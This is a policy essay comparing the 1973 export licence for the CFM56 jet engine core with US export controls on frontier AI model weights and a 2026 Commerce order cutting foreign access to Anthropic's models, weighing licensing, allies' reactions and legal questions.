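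The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that foreign rivals can distil the model. The essay answers that the law does not treat showing someone a finished program as this kind of export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because Chinese companies have distilled American models on an industrial scale. Even so, distillation would justify controls on suspicious bulk users much better than it would justify banning every foreign student who wants help with coursework.

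Another weakness of the letter was that it cited a regulation about military intelligence services in particular countries, yet applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question in this case.

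The order had a stronger legal basis where it covered Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Giving them that access probably counts as releasing technology, according to the Harvard essay. This part of the order resembled the ban on Snecma's staff entering the locked room. The CFM56 deal had no equivalent to the order's ban on foreign users.

### A secret to keep or a use to prevent

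The American government wanted people to use the CFM56. Every sale brought GE half of the revenue, and an airline flying passengers with the engine did the United States no harm. The 1973 licence therefore restricted what Snecma could learn and left ordinary use alone. The three sets of controls compare like this:

| | Engine licence, 1973 | Rule on weights, 2025 | Order to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
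| What needed permission | Sending the core to France | Sending advanced closed weights abroad | Sending the models abroad or letting foreigners use them |
| Main fear | Foreigners learning to make the core | Theft and misuse of the weights | Hostile intelligence services using the models |
| Foreign customers | Could buy the engine | Could use the models over a network | Lost access |
| Review | State, Defense, Treasury and White House | Commerce with other departments | Commerce alone |
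| Outcome | Deal went ahead | Withdrawn before taking effect | Withdrawn after 18 days |

American officials did control how engines were used when the use worried them. For instance, they would have let Sweden put its American fighter engines only in aircraft for its own forces. But an airliner is fairly easy to tell from a fighter, whereas a model asked to find the flaws in a program gives the same answer whether the customer means to fix or exploit them.

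A foreign spy with a false account can ask Fable for help without having its weights, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent this kind of misuse. The developer has to rely on filters, identity checks and monitoring, all of which are imperfect. For Fable, Anthropic had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a change it said had hurt it with customers. Anthropic also doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If it is right, no current model could meet a government standard that allowed no jailbreaks.

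Closed weights make it much easier to stop people using a model. The government could cut off access to Fable worldwide in one evening because customers had no copies. It could not have grounded every CFM56 that way, or switched off a model on a customer's disconnected server. So a developer that guards its weights well also gives its government a very effective way to shut off access, and foreign customers have to trust both the developer and that government.

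Cutting off access to a model works only until someone publishes an equally capable one. Chinese open-weight models are a few months behind in hacking, so a ban on using a closed American model mostly gains time, which is valuable if people use it to repair software. The executive order told officials to set up a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate the repairs. But switching off Fable and Mythos also took them away from the people doing those repairs. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, concluded that the shutdown had hurt defenders.

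### The other terms of 1973

Nixon also required an agreement with France on protecting the core. The 2025 rule had a similar requirement for chips. Companies outside the 18 favoured places could get special approval to run large data centres only if their government had an arrangement with the US government. If either government ended the arrangement, the approval could end too.

A similar agreement for weights would be most useful against a host government that can enter the building, because the chips' own protection is weakest there. The host could promise not to seize or tamper with the servers, to prosecute anyone who did, and to allow inspections. Inspectors could not tell whether someone had already made a secret copy, so the agreement would depend mainly on the host's wish to keep receiving new models. This incentive is stronger than it may seem, because newer models soon surpass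 a stolen one. But a government that wanted one model for a single urgent purpose might accept losing access to later models.

Delay carries over to AI more easily. GE's wait before exporting the core gave the United States time to improve on it. The 30 days in the executive order are meant for testing a model and preparing defences, and the wait affects Americans too. A full 30-day delay uses up about a quarter of a leading model's lead if it is four months ahead of the free ones, and a tenth if it is ten months ahead. Developers would feel that loss, though most could bear it if they knew in advance how long the wait would be. OpenAI accepted its delay, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default.

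A trade concession would be the easiest term to copy, since governments can always bargain over something that others want. In 1973 the French agreed not to seek new tariffs on American aircraft. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes the administration's limits on AI as part of a more transactional approach to alliances. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware, while Washington was restricting Europe's access to the best models. No public document links the EU's decision to join with those restrictions. But a spokesman for the European Commission said that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation", which suggests that Brussels expected Washington to raise them.

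If the United States uses access to a model as a bargaining tool, foreign governments will find it harder to believe American warnings that the model is dangerous. Bargaining over the CFM56 in 1973 likewise made American security concerns harder to believe, because a tariff promise could not protect the engine's technology.

Recoupment has no real counterpart for these models. American taxpayers had paid for the F101's core, and GE's contract for the bomber engine gave the government a claim on foreign sales, but private investors and customers paid to train Fable and GPT-5.6. The government could reasonably charge developers for testing their models, but a royalty on foreign sales would look like an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

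### What the state can demand of a private developer

The government took Fable off the market within hours, even though it had not paid for the model's development, after having negotiated for months over the GE core that it had funded. Export law applies to private as well as public technology, so the $100 million that taxpayers had spent on the core mattered mainly to the argument about royalties.

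As the paying customer for the F101, the Air Force presumably also had its own engineers, test results and reports from GE, and could judge what the French might learn. Commerce had to judge Fable partly from a jailbreak report, which apparently came from Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic says the government had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, so officials already knew something about them. The best argument for early access under the executive order is that it should give officials more of the kind of information the Air Force had.

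As a customer, the government can also put pressure on a developer. The Defense Department has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms, according to the Center for American Progress. For a large developer, losing military contracts may matter less than the signal the label sends to every other customer.

The American government also has some power over foreign developers through chips. The 2025 rule would have covered closed weights trained abroad if they were above the threshold and the developer used advanced chips made with American technology. A Swedish or Emirati company would have needed American permission, or an exemption, to send its own model to another country. The government had no comparable power over a European engine that contained no American parts.

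Developers have some power of their own, because they can sue and because the government needs their models for cyber defence. The executive order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. If an administration drove developers to stop cooperating, it would have fewer tools to offer.

### The case for a licence

A developer bears only part of the harm if someone uses its model to shut down a hospital, so it has less reason than the public to be careful. It also knows less than an intelligence service about who is trying to misuse the model. The Defense Department made a similar point in 1973 when it refused to let GE decide how much protection the core needed. A mistake with weights may be permanent, so it is reasonable for a developer to ask the government for permission first.

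Even Anthropic, which had just lost two products, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Adam Conner, who wrote the October article on open questions, also thinks the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Writing for the Center for American Progress, he wants Congress to combine that power with public disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

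Much of the criticism of the June order concerned how the government acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that no other departments had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). In 1973 the State and Defense Departments disagreed openly in front of the president, which led to a compromise that let the sale go ahead. A similar review in June might have produced a narrower order, such as one that restricted only Fable's use for hacking. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

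The best defence of what Commerce did is that it may have needed to act quickly. If officials really believed that a hostile service was about to use Fable against American networks, they could not have waited nine months, as GE did. But an emergency power can come with a short time limit and a prompt hearing afterwards.

### The case against

A government that approves each model can also favour its friends. Conner imagines one political party getting the newest model before an election but not the other, or officials holding back one company's model while its competitor's goes on sale. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make such abuse hard to detect. In June, the administration's quarrel with Anthropic gave people reason to doubt its motives, even if the danger was real.

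Licensing weights also raises a free-speech question, because publishing them may count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the law is unclear but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. These would mean clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. They would also help developers that only want to sell access.

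In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home. They are right about general abilities, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months may still be worthwhile, but only if the benefit outweighs the lost sales and goodwill.

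### Allies left outside

The 2025 rule gave close allies better terms than other countries, but the June order applied equally to a French hospital and a Chinese intelligence officer. After the controls ended, Anthropic resumed expanding Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. It had planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. At the start of July, the EU was still asking for access and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. A senior official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help to set the standards instead of having them imposed.

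Flanigan warned Nixon that if he refused the engine licence again, the Europeans might build an engine without American involvement. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI developer Cohere now gives a similar warning about AI models. He told Axios that governments will work with American companies where they can and "build around what we can't." Cohere would gain if governments looked for alternatives to the big American developers, so his prediction is partly a sales pitch. But it fits what governments have done before when a supplier seemed unreliable.

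Building a European or Canadian model to match the best American ones would be very expensive and would probably still require American-designed chips. An ally can instead download a Chinese open-weight model, adapt it, and accept being several months behind. A ministry could make this switch in weeks, far faster than Europe could have built its own engine.

American developers therefore have less to fear from allies building their own frontier models than from allies settling for slightly worse ones that nobody can switch off. RANE expects the restrictions to help Chinese companies sell abroad. Eighteen days without Fable probably weren't enough to make many customers leave. But the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios, so a foreign hospital that depends on an American model now has good reason to keep a second one ready.
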